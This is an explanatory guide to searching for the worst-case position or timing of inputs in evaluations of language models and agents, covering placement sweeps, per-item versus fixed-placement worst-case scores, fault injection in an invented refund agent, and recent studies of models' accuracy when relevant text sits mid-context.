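# How to search for the worst-case timing and placement of inputs in evaluations of AI systems

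## What a worst-case search over timing and placement measures

In a worst-case search over timing and placement, the tester keeps the content of an input the same, changes where it sits in the text the AI system reads or when it arrives during a task, and looks for the position or moment at which the system does worst. Many evaluations leave position to habit or chance and report one average score. That score may be correct for the test conditions, but the system may behave very differently for a user whose documents arrive in a different order.

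### Models, contexts and agents

A language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. At each step, the model takes all the text so far, called its context, and adds one token to it. The context includes whatever the developer and the user supplied (instructions, documents, earlier conversation, the question itself) and everything the model has written. Many current models have a maximum context length, or context window, of at least 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

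Many models also write a reasoning trace, intermediate text before the final answer, which takes up room in the context window like any other text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, had to trim their test material for one model because its reasoning mode reserves up to 64,000 of the window's 128,000 tokens for the trace.

An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools over several steps. If asked to book a hotel, it might search for rooms, read the prices, reserve one and send a confirmation. Its trajectory is the full sequence of its steps and the responses it receives.

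Placement here means where an input sits in the context or when it arrives during a run. For a model that answers a single prompt, these are nearly the same, since later inputs sit later in the context. For an agent, timing also matters because of what the agent has already done when the input arrives. For example, an agent booking a hotel can repeat a failed search, but if the reservation call fails, the reservation may still have gone through, and trying again may book a second room.

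Some of the inputs that matter most to an agent are failures, which testers produce on purpose in a practice known as fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication errors between AI agents, explains that many such faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. *SSCBench* (2026), which examines how much these tests prove, describes the usual procedure. The tester picks a task and an agent, introduces an error at one of the agent's tool calls, records the trajectory, and derives an outcome from it, such as whether the agent finished the task or carried the false information into a later action. The choice of tool call determines the error's placement, which affects what the agent can still learn afterwards. The correct information may turn up in a later call before the false version has done any harm, after it has done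 harm, or not at all.

A sweep is a set of tests that changes an input's placement and keeps its content the same. The placements worth testing, called the admissible set, are those that could occur in use and leave the task solvable. Without this restriction, making any system fail would be trivial, because a tester could deliver the question after the answer is due.

### What an average hides

Suppose a tester tries twenty placements and reports an average score of 90% (the numbers are invented). The system might score 90% at every placement, or it might score 95% at nineteen and 0% at the twentieth, which also averages 90% to the nearest point. In the second case, a product that uses the twentieth placement would never work, and its developer couldn't tell that from the average.

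Zhang and colleagues found a gap of this size when they tested the model MiMo-v2-Flash in a context of about 64,000 tokens, padded with other maths problems and their solutions. The model scored 96% with the question at the end and 8% with the question in the middle. The average score on a test that put half its questions in each position would have been 52%, far from the score in either position. Benchmarks built from natural documents would not reveal the gap either, because each document determines where the relevant passage appears, and benchmark designers seldom vary or report that position.

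The obvious remedy is to report a separate score for each placement (a position-resolved result). This shows the weak point directly, but it doesn't settle how to turn the scores into a single worst-case figure. The two ways of doing so can give completely different results.

### Three quantities

Write f(x, p) for the score of test item x at placement p. The score may be 1 for a solved item and 0 for a failed one. Since most models answer with some randomness, it is better to think of f(x, p) as the share of runs that would succeed if the tester repeated the same test many times. Three summaries of these scores then matter:

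- The average over placements is the mean over p of the mean over x of f(x, p).
- The score at the worst fixed placement is the minimum over p of the mean over x of f(x, p).
- The per-item worst case is the mean over x of the minimum over p of f(x, p).

The two worst-case figures use the same operations in opposite order. For the worst fixed placement, the tester averages the scores over the items at each placement, then picks the placement with the lowest average. For the per-item worst case, the tester finds the placement with the lowest score for each item, then averages those scores. The two figures can differ with as few as two items and two placements.

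| | Placement A | Placement B | Lowest score for the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean over items | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Suppose a test has two items and two placements, and the system solves item 1 only at placement A and item 2 only at placement B. It scores 50% at each placement, so the score at the worst fixed placement is also 50%, and a chart of score by placement would be flat. But the system fails each item at one of the placements, so the per-item worst case is 0%.

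The per-item worst case can be far below both the average and the worst fixed placement. Suppose a system is tested on ten items at ten placements, and it fails each item at exactly one placement, a different one for each item. Every placement scores 90%, so the average and the worst fixed placement are both 90%. The per-item worst case is 0%, because every item has a placement at which the system fails. Whether this is a good system depends on who or what decides the placement.

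The per-item figure can never be the higher of the two. Fix any placement p. For each item, the lowest score over all placements is at most the score at p, because p is one of the placements over which the minimum runs. Averaging over the items preserves the inequality, so the per-item worst case is at most the mean score at p. This holds for every p, including the worst one. And since the lowest of a set of means cannot exceed their average, the whole ordering is:

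per-item worst case ≤ score at the worst fixed placement ≤ average over placements

The two worst-case figures are equal only when one placement is the worst, or tied for worst, for every item. If the system in the table had solved both items at A and neither at B, the average would still be 50%, but both worst-case figures would be 0%. A large gap between the two worst-case figures means that different items fail in different places, so avoiding one bad position will not fix the system.

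Both figures also depend on how many placements the tester includes. Adding a placement can lower the minimum but never raise it, whereas the average may move either way. So if one system has a worst-case score of 70% over five placements and another has 60% over fifty, the second is not necessarily weaker, since its score may be lower only because the tester tried more placements.

### Which question each figure answers

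The average estimates how often the system will succeed in ordinary use, where inputs land in various places, but only if the placements in the test occur about as often as they do in use. For computers that must survive faults, *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) recommends keeping bias low by drawing both the faults and the workload at random from those expected in operation. *The Art of Fault Injection* (Benso and Di Carlo, 2011) warns against giving everything equal weight, because a function that a program runs many times then counts no more than a piece of code it runs once. Averaging a language model's results evenly over ten depths of a document would be the equivalent mistake if nearly all users put their question last.

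Some products give every customer the same fixed layout. For example, the developer might put retrieved documents above the user's question and company policy above the documents. If the layout is already settled, the relevant number is the score at that placement. If the layout is still open, or if others will build on the model being evaluated, the score at the worst fixed placement matters, because it is the lowest average score on these items that any single admissible placement would give.

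The per-item worst case fits an adversary who can look at each case and choose the moment or position to suit it. An attacker who plants the same text at the same depth in thousands of documents, without seeing the rest of each document, can do no better on average than the worst fixed placement. An attacker who can read each document first and try several positions is closer to the per-item figure. The per-item figure is also relevant to bad luck that varies from case to case, but only as a lower bound on performance, since chance will not produce the least favourable placement every time. A per-item worst case of 0% does not mean that a system in ordinary use, with no adversary, will always fail.

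Research on prompt wording has used a similar per-item figure. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) tests models on sets of differently phrased queries with the same meaning and takes performance on the worst phrasing as a lower bound. For Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model, the worst performance was 9.38%, which was 45.48 percentage points below its best. The same calculation can be used for placement, but the numbers do not carry over because the model is old and the study varies wording instead.

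### Origins in engineering

Engineers have treated the timing of a fault as a test variable for decades. In *Software-Implemented Fault Insertion*, Czeck, Siewiorek and Segall (1987) used software to insert faults into a fault-tolerant computer called FTMP. They report that the time the machine took to detect a fault depended on when they inserted the fault and on the system's workload. Benso and Di Carlo define a fault by its type, location and injection time, so there are M × L × T possible experiments, where M is the number of types, L the number of locations and T the number of injection times. Traditional hardware testing has only M × L. The extra factor is a large part of why testers of fault tolerance cannot try everything. Benso and Di Carlo recommend random selection for rating how a system behaves and hand-picked cases for exposing design flaws.

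Sometimes a test can try every possible moment. *How SQLite Is Tested* describes how the database engine SQLite is tested for running out of memory. The test replaces the routine that allocates memory with one that fails on the first request, runs a database operation, and checks that SQLite handled the failure correctly. It then repeats this with the failure on the second request, then the third, and so on until the operation finishes without reaching the simulated failure. The whole loop runs twice, once with a single failure and once with every later request failing too. This is a complete sweep over timing, and the pass mark is a per-item worst case of 100%, because mishandling a failure at any one moment counts as a bug.

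Software companies have extended the practice to live services under the name chaos engineering, which grew out of a set of tools at Netflix. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) claims to be the first to apply chaos engineering systematically to agents built on language models.

A second line of work comes from real-time computing, where a task that finishes late has failed. *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment* (Liu and Layland, 1973) defines a task's critical instant as the moment at which a request for it takes longest to complete. The paper proves that, when tasks have fixed priorities, this happens when the task is requested at the same time as all higher-priority tasks. An engineer therefore needs to check only the case where all tasks are requested at once, because if every task meets its deadline then, it will do so under any other timing. The proof assumes,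 among other things, that requests recur at regular intervals and that tasks do not depend on one another.

When tasks arrive irregularly, engineers search for the worst arrival times instead. *Combining Genetic Algorithms and Constraint Programming to Support Stress Testing* (Di Alesio, Briand and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example of why this is useful. A short task takes two units of time and, on finishing, starts a long task, which needs three units and must finish within four. An alarm task needs two units and interrupts whatever is running. If the alarm arrives during the short task, everything still finishes on time. If it arrives during the long task, that task takes five units and misses its deadline, even though the total work is the same. Related methods look for the most probable route to a failure, as *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) does for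 aircraft collision avoidance.

Language models have no known counterpart to the critical instant, a placement that can be identified in advance as the worst from theory. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* found no shortcut for identifying the worst phrasing, either across models or for a particular model. Placement may be more regular than wording, but until someone shows that it is, a tester has to find the worst placement by measurement.

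## Choosing what to vary and keeping the conditions comparable

Before running a sweep, a tester has to decide which placements to try, how to describe them and what to keep the same across them. An invented example of a refund agent, with made-up numbers, illustrates these decisions.

An online shop uses the agent to handle refund requests. At the start of a run, the agent's context contains the shop's instructions, its policy documents, the customer's message and the order history. The most important policy sentence requires a manager's approval before payment of any refund above $200. The agent then looks up the order, checks the delivery, asks for approval if necessary, calls the payment tool and writes to the customer, making one tool call at each step. A run succeeds if the customer receives whatever refund the policy allows, and only once.

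The tester varies the depth of the policy sentence in the starting context and the step at which a tool call times out, leaving the agent with no answer. There are 11 possible depths, from 0% (the beginning) to 100% (the end) in increments of ten percentage points, and 20 possible steps. A placement in this example is therefore one depth paired with one step.

Official guidance offers principles for planning a test like this, but no specific procedure. The fullest recent document is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends keeping results comparable, testing under conditions close to real use, and controlling costs. It also suggests reporting worst-case statistics for risk assessment and average accuracy for typical performance.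 However, it is meant for evaluators who use existing tests, and it leaves problems specific to agents to other documents. NIST, the US standards institute, has issued two drafts with a wider scope. The one announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers agents as well as models. The other, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), describes a four-stage method for organisations that build their own evaluations.

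### Which placements are fair

A placement belongs in the admissible set only if it could occur in use. The tester can check this by reading the code that assembles the context and a sample of real logs. If the shop's software always puts the policy documents first, a policy sentence would never appear at 90% depth, so that placement is excluded. If a search tool retrieves the documents and ranks them separately for each customer, the sentence could appear almost anywhere. The example assumes the shop uses such a search tool, so all 11 depths are admissible.

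Time-outs raise a different problem, because a run may end before the time-out is due. If a run finishes at step 12 and the tester still counts it under a time-out planned for step 18, late time-outs will look milder than they are. Dropping such runs can also bias the results, because the runs that do reach step 18 may be the ones in which the agent was already in difficulty. The example mostly avoids this by using tasks that need at least 20 tool calls even when nothing goes wrong. A few runs will still stop early, and the tester should keep them in the score and report how often the planned time-out happened.

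The task must also stay solvable. The tester can't judge this from low scores, because the search is designed to find them, and discarding every placement that scores near zero would discard the most important findings. The tester has to check solvability with something other than the system under test. For the refund agent, the tester can write a script with the right decision built in, start it just after the time-out, and see whether it can still produce the right outcome within the step limit. If it can't, the tester should remove the placement or repair the test.

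Several things could make the script fail. If the software deletes the oldest text when the context fills up, it may delete a policy sentence at 0% depth before the agent needs it. If the agent may take only 20 steps, a time-out at step 20 leaves no step for a second attempt. After a time-out on the payment call, the agent needs a way to look up the payment. The tester also has to decide whether the payment went through and use the same outcome in every run, because a lost request and a lost reply are different faults that look the same to the agent.

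A rougher check is to compare scores with and without the full information. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from agents' instructions and supplied it partway through the run. They also ran every task with complete instructions and with the information missing throughout. On one set of office tasks, where the removed information was a rule or threshold, the agents scored 0% even with complete instructions. On another set, they scored 12% both with complete instructions and with the information missing. Neither set could therefore be used to measure the effect of timing.

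It can be hard to tell whether a placement is fair. In one of their examples, the task was to export data for use in a spreadsheet, and the message asking for a particular format came 90% of the way through, when all the models had already finished the export in the wrong format. Whether this placement is fair depends on whether the agent still had the steps and tools to convert the file.

The tester should write down the admissible set before seeing any results. Otherwise a developer could raise a worst-case score by deciding afterwards that the worst placement was unrealistic. The International Network describes this kind of preregistration as best practice, with evaluators documenting and approving their experiments before they start work on the model.

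### How to describe a placement

A tester can describe the same placement in several ways, and the choice matters when contexts or runs differ in length. Relative depth gives an inserted sentence's position as a share of the context. This matches the beginning, middle and end of any two contexts, but not the distance from the sentence to the end. At 50% depth, 4,000 tokens follow the sentence in an 8,000-token context and 32,000 follow it in a 64,000-token context. An absolute count, such as 2,000 tokens before the end, keeps that distance equal, but the same count puts the sentence in the middle of a 4,000-token context and very near the end of a 64,000-token one. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the token count of the same passage varies between models.

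Total length can also be measured in two ways, in tokens or as a share of the model's context window, and two sweeps can seem to contradict each other only because they used different measures. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) used the share in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, because 32,000 tokens can fill one model's window and only a fraction of another's. The models' weakness for information in the middle was strongest when the input filled no more than half the window. In fuller windows, accuracy depended on how close the information was to the end. This may explain why studies with inputs of up to 6,000 tokens had found a weakness in the middle and one with about 100,000 tokens had not. The models tested were open ones that are now several generations old, so the halfway mark may not hold for current systems.

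An agent's context also grows during the run. A policy sentence at the end of a 10,000-token starting context is only halfway down once tool results have added another 10,000 tokens. The tester therefore has to specify when depth is measured, and the start of the run is the simplest choice. The growth also links the two factors in the refund example, because the later the time-out occurs, the more text has been added after the policy sentence.

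Time-outs can be placed by step number, which is easy to set and keeps the amount of prior work the same in every run. But step 9 may be an order look-up in one task and the payment in another. Suppose an agent copes with every time-out except one on the payment call, after which it always pays twice. If half the tasks reach the payment at step 9 and half at step 14, the success rate by step number will be 50% at each of those steps and 100% elsewhere. Grouping the same runs by event gives 0% at the payment call and 100% everywhere else, so the developer can see what to fix.

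Tying the time-out to an event, such as the first payment call, would show this directly. But some runs never reach the event, for example when the agent rightly refuses a refund. The score then covers only some of the tasks, and two agents may be scored on different ones. The tester also has to guess in advance which event matters. For the refund agent, sweeping by step number and logging which tool each time-out hit is better. If the payment call falls within the 20 steps, the sweep will include it, and the tester can sort the results by event afterwards without rerunning anything.

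When normal run lengths vary widely, the tester can place the fault a set fraction of the way through the normal run. Gulati and colleagues placed their messages this way, at five points. But on tasks that a model usually finished in one action, all five points fell on that action.

Inputs will often land slightly away from their planned positions, so the log should record where each one was actually placed. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted reasoning traces at five points between 10% and 90% of their length, and moved each interruption to the nearest break between reasoning steps.

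### Holding the rest constant

A sweep measures the effect of placement only if nothing else changes. When the tester moves the policy sentence, they must delete it from its old position so that the total length stays the same, and the surrounding documents should keep their wording and order. The sentence must also make sense at all 11 depths. If it mentions "the exceptions listed above," moving it above the list makes it wrong, and any confusion this caused would look like an effect of depth.

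The tester should use the same tasks at every placement. Otherwise, a placement that happened to get the hard tasks would look like a weak point, and the tester couldn't calculate the per-item worst case, which requires a score for every item at every placement. Each run also needs a fresh copy of the order database, because the refund agent changes the records and a refund from one run would show up as already paid in the next.

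The same applies to the model's settings and the scoring. The International Network says that scoring should always be comparable, but allows prompts to differ between models when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. Within a placement sweep, the prompt wording should stay the same, because a prompt tuned with the policy sentence at one depth may favour that depth. The Network also notes that outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, and that commercial providers may change how they serve a model. If a tester works through the placements in order over several days, a change by the provider could be mistaken for an effect of placement. Running the placements in random order spreads the effect of any such change across the sweep.

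### Clean runs and harmless insertions

A time-out withholds the tool's answer from the agent and also puts an unexpected message in the middle of its work. To separate the two effects, the tester needs a clean run, with no time-out, and a run with a harmless insertion at the same step. For the refund agent, the insertion could be the tool's normal answer plus a notice about next month's maintenance, roughly as long as the time-out message. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent succeeds in 90% of clean runs, 85% of runs with the notice and 60% of runs with the time-out. The interruption then accounts for 5 of the 30 lost points, and the missing answer accounts for the other 25.

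The policy sentence needs controls too. The tester can leave it in its usual place and put an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one about gift wrapping, at the depth under test. It's also worth running the tasks without the policy sentence. If the agent still asks for approval, that behavior doesn't depend on the sentence, and the tester will learn very little from moving it.

von Recum and colleagues used a fuller set of controls. At each of their five points they made seven kinds of change to the model's reasoning. Some were meant to be harmless, such as a rewording or a step written by another model. Others were noise, such as random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia, and the rest were misleading, such as a false mathematical fact. Except for the rewording, which covered the whole trace so far, each change affected only the latest step. Comparing noise with a false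 fact at the same point helps to show how much of the damage comes from the falsehood.

They also kept only problems that every model had already solved, so that later errors would come from the interventions. This removes tasks the models can't solve, but it doesn't replace a clean run. A model that solves a problem 70% of the time may well pass the filter and then fail by chance, which will look like an effect of the interruption.

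Gulati and colleagues did not include a condition with a harmless message, and one of their results is hard to interpret. On code-repair tasks with a missing data source, agents scored 100% when the information arrived a tenth of the way through the run, but only 83% when the instructions contained it from the start. They consider such reversals consistent with chance in small samples, and add that a separate message may stand out more than the same words inside a long prompt. Sending the separate message before the first action would have tested the second explanation.

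### One factor at a time, or both together

Varying two factors one at a time takes fewer tests than trying every combination. The tester keeps the time-out at a reference step and tries the policy sentence at all 11 depths, then keeps the policy sentence at a reference depth and tries the time-out at all 20 steps. One placement appears in both sets, so the total is 11 + 20 − 1 = 30 placements. Crossing the factors, which means testing every depth with every step, takes 11 × 20 = 220.

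The cheap way can miss the worst placement altogether. Here are four of the refund agent's invented results:

| | Time-out at the reference step | Time-out moved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy sentence at the reference depth | 80% | 80% |
| Policy sentence moved | 80% | 60% |

A tester who changes one factor at a time sees only the three cells with 80% and wrongly concludes that neither depth nor timing matters. Changing either factor alone leaves success at 80%, so if the effects simply added up, changing both would also give 80%. The actual figure is 60%, and statisticians call this difference of −20 points an interaction, which means that the effect of one factor depends on the setting of the other. One possible cause is that the agent goes back to check the rules after a late time-out, and finds the policy sentence when it is at the top of the context but overlooks it when it is in the middle.

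Engineers have met the same problem in industry. In *Articles and Reports by George E.P. Box*, the statistician George Box describes an experiment in which changing both the shape of a bearing's outer ring and the heat treatment of its inner ring made the bearings last about five times as long. Changing either alone had little effect. Companies had made such bearings for decades, and Box suggests that they missed the improvement because most engineers varied one factor at a time.

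Language models show large interactions too. Zhang and colleagues crossed position with filler and length, and found that MiMo-v2-Flash's weakness in the middle of a long context depended on the filler. The model scored 2 points higher in the middle than at the end when neutral prose replaced the worked maths solutions. Keeping the filler constant makes a sweep fair, but the result then holds only for that filler. A tester who wants to make a broader claim has to include filler as another factor.

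Crossing also yields more information per run than the number of placements suggests. If every placement gets 200 runs, the crossed sweep averages each depth over 20 × 200 = 4,000 runs, because each depth appears with all 20 steps. Varying one factor at a time gives only 200 runs per depth. With either method, the result for any single pair of depth and step comes from only 200 runs.

### What the full sweep costs

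Those 200 runs come from 40 tasks, each repeated five times because the agent's behaviour varies between runs. The full sweep of the invented refund agent takes 220 × 40 × 5 = 44,000 runs, compared with 6,000 for varying one factor at a time. Clean runs at every depth would add 11 × 200 = 2,200. Harmless notices at every step, with the policy sentence at its reference depth, would add 4,000. Testing three kinds of filler instead of one would triple the main sweep to 132,000.

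Gulati and colleagues paid about $4,200 for 6,348 runs, or 66 cents each. At that rate, 44,000 runs would cost about $29,000, though the figure could be far higher or lower for another model or for longer tasks. Veseli and colleagues report spending about $10,000 on their full set of experiments on one commercial model, GPT-4 Turbo, with the relevant text at only three positions. Both studies used far fewer placements than the refund example. Testing fewer placements saves money, but five points along a run can easily miss a weakness confined to one step in twenty.

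The International Network advises evaluators to begin with small runs that check whether the test works. For the refund agent, running four tasks once at each of the grid's four corners takes only 16 runs. These will show whether the time-out occurs when it should, whether the log records it, and whether the scoring detects a double payment. The tester should also set aside extra tasks before the sweep begins, because a confirmation run will need tasks that were not used to find the bad placement.

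If 44,000 runs are still too many, the tester can run only some of the combinations in the grid, which is called a fractional factorial design. *Process Improvement*, a chapter of NIST's engineering handbook, covers these designs, which have long been used in industry. Because some combinations are missing, the tester can't separate certain effects and sees only their sum. Fractional factorials are good at showing which factors matter on average, but they can easily skip the one bad cell in a grid of 220. Finding that cell in few runs requires a search that uses early results to decide where to test next.

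## Moving the relevant information through a long context

A depth sweep moves one piece of text from the beginning of a long context to the end and measures how well the model uses it at each depth. For the refund agent, the sweep runs the tasks with the policy sentence at each of the 11 depths and no time-out.

### How to run a depth sweep

1. Write test items, each with a relevant passage, a question and an answer that is easy to check. For the refund agent, these are the policy sentence, the customer's request and the correct refund.
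2. Run each item without filler, once with the relevant passage and once without it. The difference shows how much the passage can help. When Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, did this, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly from memory and 88.3% when it had only the document with the answer.
3. Choose the filler and check that it doesn't contain another answer. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, hid invented facts in the script of a television series, and also asked the questions with those facts removed, in case the script itself supplied an answer.
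4. Set the total length and insert the passage. In a context of L tokens, a passage of n tokens at depth d (from 0 to 1) has d × (L − n) tokens of filler before it and the rest after it. A 100-token passage at 25% depth in an 8,100-token context therefore has 2,000 tokens before it and 6,000 after it. If that point falls inside a sentence, use the nearest sentence break.
5. Keep the question in one place, usually the end, and make sure the prompt identifies the question that the model should answer.
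6. Run every item at every depth with the same filler. For the invented refund agent, these are the 2,200 clean runs.
7. Plot the average score against depth. Then repeat the sweep at other lengths and with other filler.

*Mixing Matters* (2026), a comparison of model architectures, also recommends reporting the full curve. It advises comparing results question by question and checking whether rewording the prompt changes them.

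Reducing the curve to one number can hide its shape. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) uses a "recency gap", which is the score near the question minus the score at the opening. Suppose a model scores 90% at both ends and 50% in the middle. Its recency gap is zero, despite the large dip. Veseli and colleagues instead calculate (first − middle) + (last − middle), which gives 80 points here. They set the result to zero unless both ends beat the middle, so a model that scores 50% at the beginning, 70% in the middle and 90% at the end gets zero, even though its recency gap is 40 points.

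### The first sweeps

Liu and colleagues asked models questions and gave them 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia, only one of which contained the answer. They varied the position of that passage. The others were those a search system ranked as most relevant to the question, so they were often on the same subject. Across 2,655 questions, accuracy was usually highest when the answer was in the first or last passage and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could fall by more than 20%, and at its worst, with 20 or 30 passages, it was below the 56.1% the model scored with no passages.

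They then tried a much simpler task, in which the model was given a random identifier and had to find its partner among up to 300 pairs in the context. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, but several other models still did worst when the requested pair was in the middle. Putting the question before the pairs as well as after them made the models nearly perfect on this task. The same change barely affected the results with Wikipedia passages, so reading the passages before the question does not fully explain the models' trouble there.

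Greg Kamradt's 2023 needle-in-a-haystack test made the depth sweep a standard check. It places one sentence (the needle) in a long document, asks for the information in it, and repeats this at many depths. Models now score close to 100% on it. In its report on "context rot", the database company Chroma cautions that this is only a simple retrieval task. Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew. Needles can be easy to find partly because they often share words with the question. According to LLM Stats, a website that tracks models, a later benchmark called NoLiMa removes most of that overlap, so the model has to connect the needle to the question by meaning.

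### What has changed since

Some models no longer show any weakness at retrieving simple facts from the middle of a long context. McKinnon, who works at Google, spread 20 invented snippets evenly through the script and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 26 questions about them. He tested seven lengths, from 13% to 92% of the model's limit of about a million tokens, with reasoning mode switched off. The model answered all 26 correctly at every length.

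This is good evidence against a large dip like the one in 2023. But each depth had only one or two questions at each length, so there were at most 14 answers per depth. A placement that failed one time in ten would have more than a 20% chance of passing all 14. Each snippet also kept the same relative depth throughout, so no fact was tested in two parts of the script. McKinnon also notes that the facts were unrelated to one another and none competed or conflicted.

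Other recent models still do worse when the relevant fact is in the middle, even in short contexts. *General Decision Models* (2026) tests DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a restricted set of outputs, on questions about one fact in a context of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. It groups the results by which fifth of the context held the fact. All three models were least accurate near the middle, where Jev scored 80.4%.

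No scores by position seem to be public yet for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI has released scores by length for Astra. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Astra scored 100% on a test with eight needles between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% between 512,000 and a million. The second figure is an average, so Astra could still do poorly when the needles are in a particular region of the context.

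### Context Rot Evaluation

Zhang and colleagues report the largest recent drops, using a test called Context Rot Evaluation. They moved the task itself, whereas Liu and colleagues moved the passage containing the answer. They put each problem, drawn from a set of school maths problems called GSM8K, either in the middle of the context or at the end. The filler was other maths problems with worked solutions, similar problems without answers, or neutral prose from Wikipedia and the news. They tested contexts of about 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens with 50 problems in each condition, first on five models and later on four newer ones. None of the 11 long-context benchmarks they reviewed varies position, filler and length together for reasoning tasks.

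The table gives accuracy at the longest length, first with the problem at the end and then with it in the middle. Zhang and colleagues report results with neutral prose for only the first five models.

| Model | Worked solutions | Unanswered questions | Neutral prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 94% → 0% | 92% → 4% | 90% → 58% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% → 8% | 98% → 4% | 98% → 100% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90% → 56% | 82% → 34% | 86% → 72% |
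| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% → 98% | 98% → 76% | 98% → 96% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98% → 92% | 96% → 60% | 98% → 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (newer) | 100% → 96% | 100% → 82% | – |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (newer) | 100% → 68% | 84% → 30% | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 (newer) | 94% → 96% | 98% → 64% | – |
| GLM-5.1 (newer) | 96% → 98% | 100% → 50% | – |

Three of the four newer models scored about the same in both positions when the filler was worked solutions. When the filler was unanswered questions, all four did worse in the middle at every length, by 16 to 56 percentage points. A developer who tried only worked solutions would have concluded that position did not hurt GLM-5.1's performance.

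Longer contexts made some of these drops much worse, but not all of them. With worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash lost 12 points at 8,000 tokens, 24 at 32,000 and 88 at 64,000. With unanswered questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 32 points at the shortest length and 16 and 18 at the longer ones.

Many of the smaller drops could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues' main table covers nine models at three lengths with worked solutions, and only six of its 27 comparisons showed a significant drop after correction for multiple comparisons. Three of those drops were Qwen's, and the other three, all at 64,000 tokens, were from MiMo-v2-Flash, MiMo-V2.5-Pro and GLM-4.7-FlashX. With 50 problems, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. When Zhang and colleagues changed the random seed, DeepSeek-V3.2's score for the middle position with unanswered questions rose from 76% to 90%,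 so much of its 22-point drop may be noise. MiMo-v2-Flash's score rose only from 8% to 12%, and its drop is too large to be explained by chance.

The pattern was less clear on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. At 8,000 tokens with worked solutions, all nine models scored lower in the middle, but only Qwen's drop was significant. Newer models were not always better. MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 22 points there, while the older MiMo-v2-Flash lost 6.

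These results also limit a claim in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests multiple-choice questions and questions about several documents. It describes models that reason before answering, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode, as almost immune to position. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same model in reasoning mode, it was almost immune with worked solutions but not with unanswered questions. Three of their four newer models also had reasoning switched on, and all three still lost 16 to 56 points with unanswered questions.

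### Whether the models answered the wrong question

Zhang and colleagues describe these drops as failures of position, but the model may instead have failed to work out which problem to solve. With two of the three fillers, the context is full of maths problems. A problem at the very end is the obvious one to solve, but a problem in the middle has many others after it, so the model depends on whatever in the prompt identifies the target. The paper does not print its prompts, so readers cannot check how clearly they identified it. If they did not identify it at all, the middle would not be a fair placement, because the task would have no single right answer.

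The prompts probably contained some clue about which problem to solve. When the surrounding problems have worked solutions, the target is the only one without an answer, so a model could find it by elimination. That is impossible when the surrounding problems are also unanswered, yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro still scored 82% with the target in the middle of a context that must have held hundreds of problems. It could hardly have done so by guessing. But a clue that was enough for DeepSeek-V4-Pro may be too weak for other models.

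The wrong answers suggest that the models often mixed up the problems. Among the first five models, 76% of the errors in the middle matched the correct answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% of the errors at the end. Some matches are coincidences, because the answers are often small whole numbers and a longer context contains more answers to match, but the difference is large. At 8,000 tokens with worked solutions, all of Qwen's wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to the last filler problem. With unanswered questions, 57% of its errors matched the answer to a filler problem but only 5% matched the answer to the last one, so the models were not simply answering whichever question came last.

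When the rest of the context is neutral prose, it contains no other maths problem that a model could mistake for the target. MiMo-v2-Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi k2.5 all scored within 4 points of their end scores at every length. GLM-4.7-FlashX lost 14 points at 64,000 tokens, which was not significant. Qwen was the exception, losing 29 points at 32,000 tokens and 30 at 64,000 over two random seeds. This is the study's best evidence of an effect of position alone, but Qwen is a small, older model.

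Zhang and colleagues also tried leaving the problem in the middle and adding a copy at the end. At 8,000 tokens, this brought all nine models to within 4 points of their normal end scores. The models could therefore solve the problems, but the test can't identify why they had failed, because the copy both puts the target back in the easiest place and makes clear which problem to solve. At 64,000 tokens, the copy fully restored MiMo-v2-Flash's score but left Qwen 10 points short and GLM-4.7-FlashX 12 points short.

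Repeating the problem in the middle, with no copy at the end, is more informative. At 8,000 tokens with unanswered questions, this raised Kimi k2.5's score from 40% to 92% and MiMo-v2-Flash's from 22% to 70%. Repetition may have helped the models identify the target, since it was now the only problem that appeared twice, but it may also have helped by giving them a second chance to take in the text. With worked solutions, Qwen's score stayed at 4% despite the repetition.

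Models can also score lower because they confuse one question with another, even when position cannot be the cause. Three models scored 28 to 46 points lower when the ARC-Challenge question came at the end, after filler made up of unanswered questions, than they did with no filler. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the filler having a similar format to the question.

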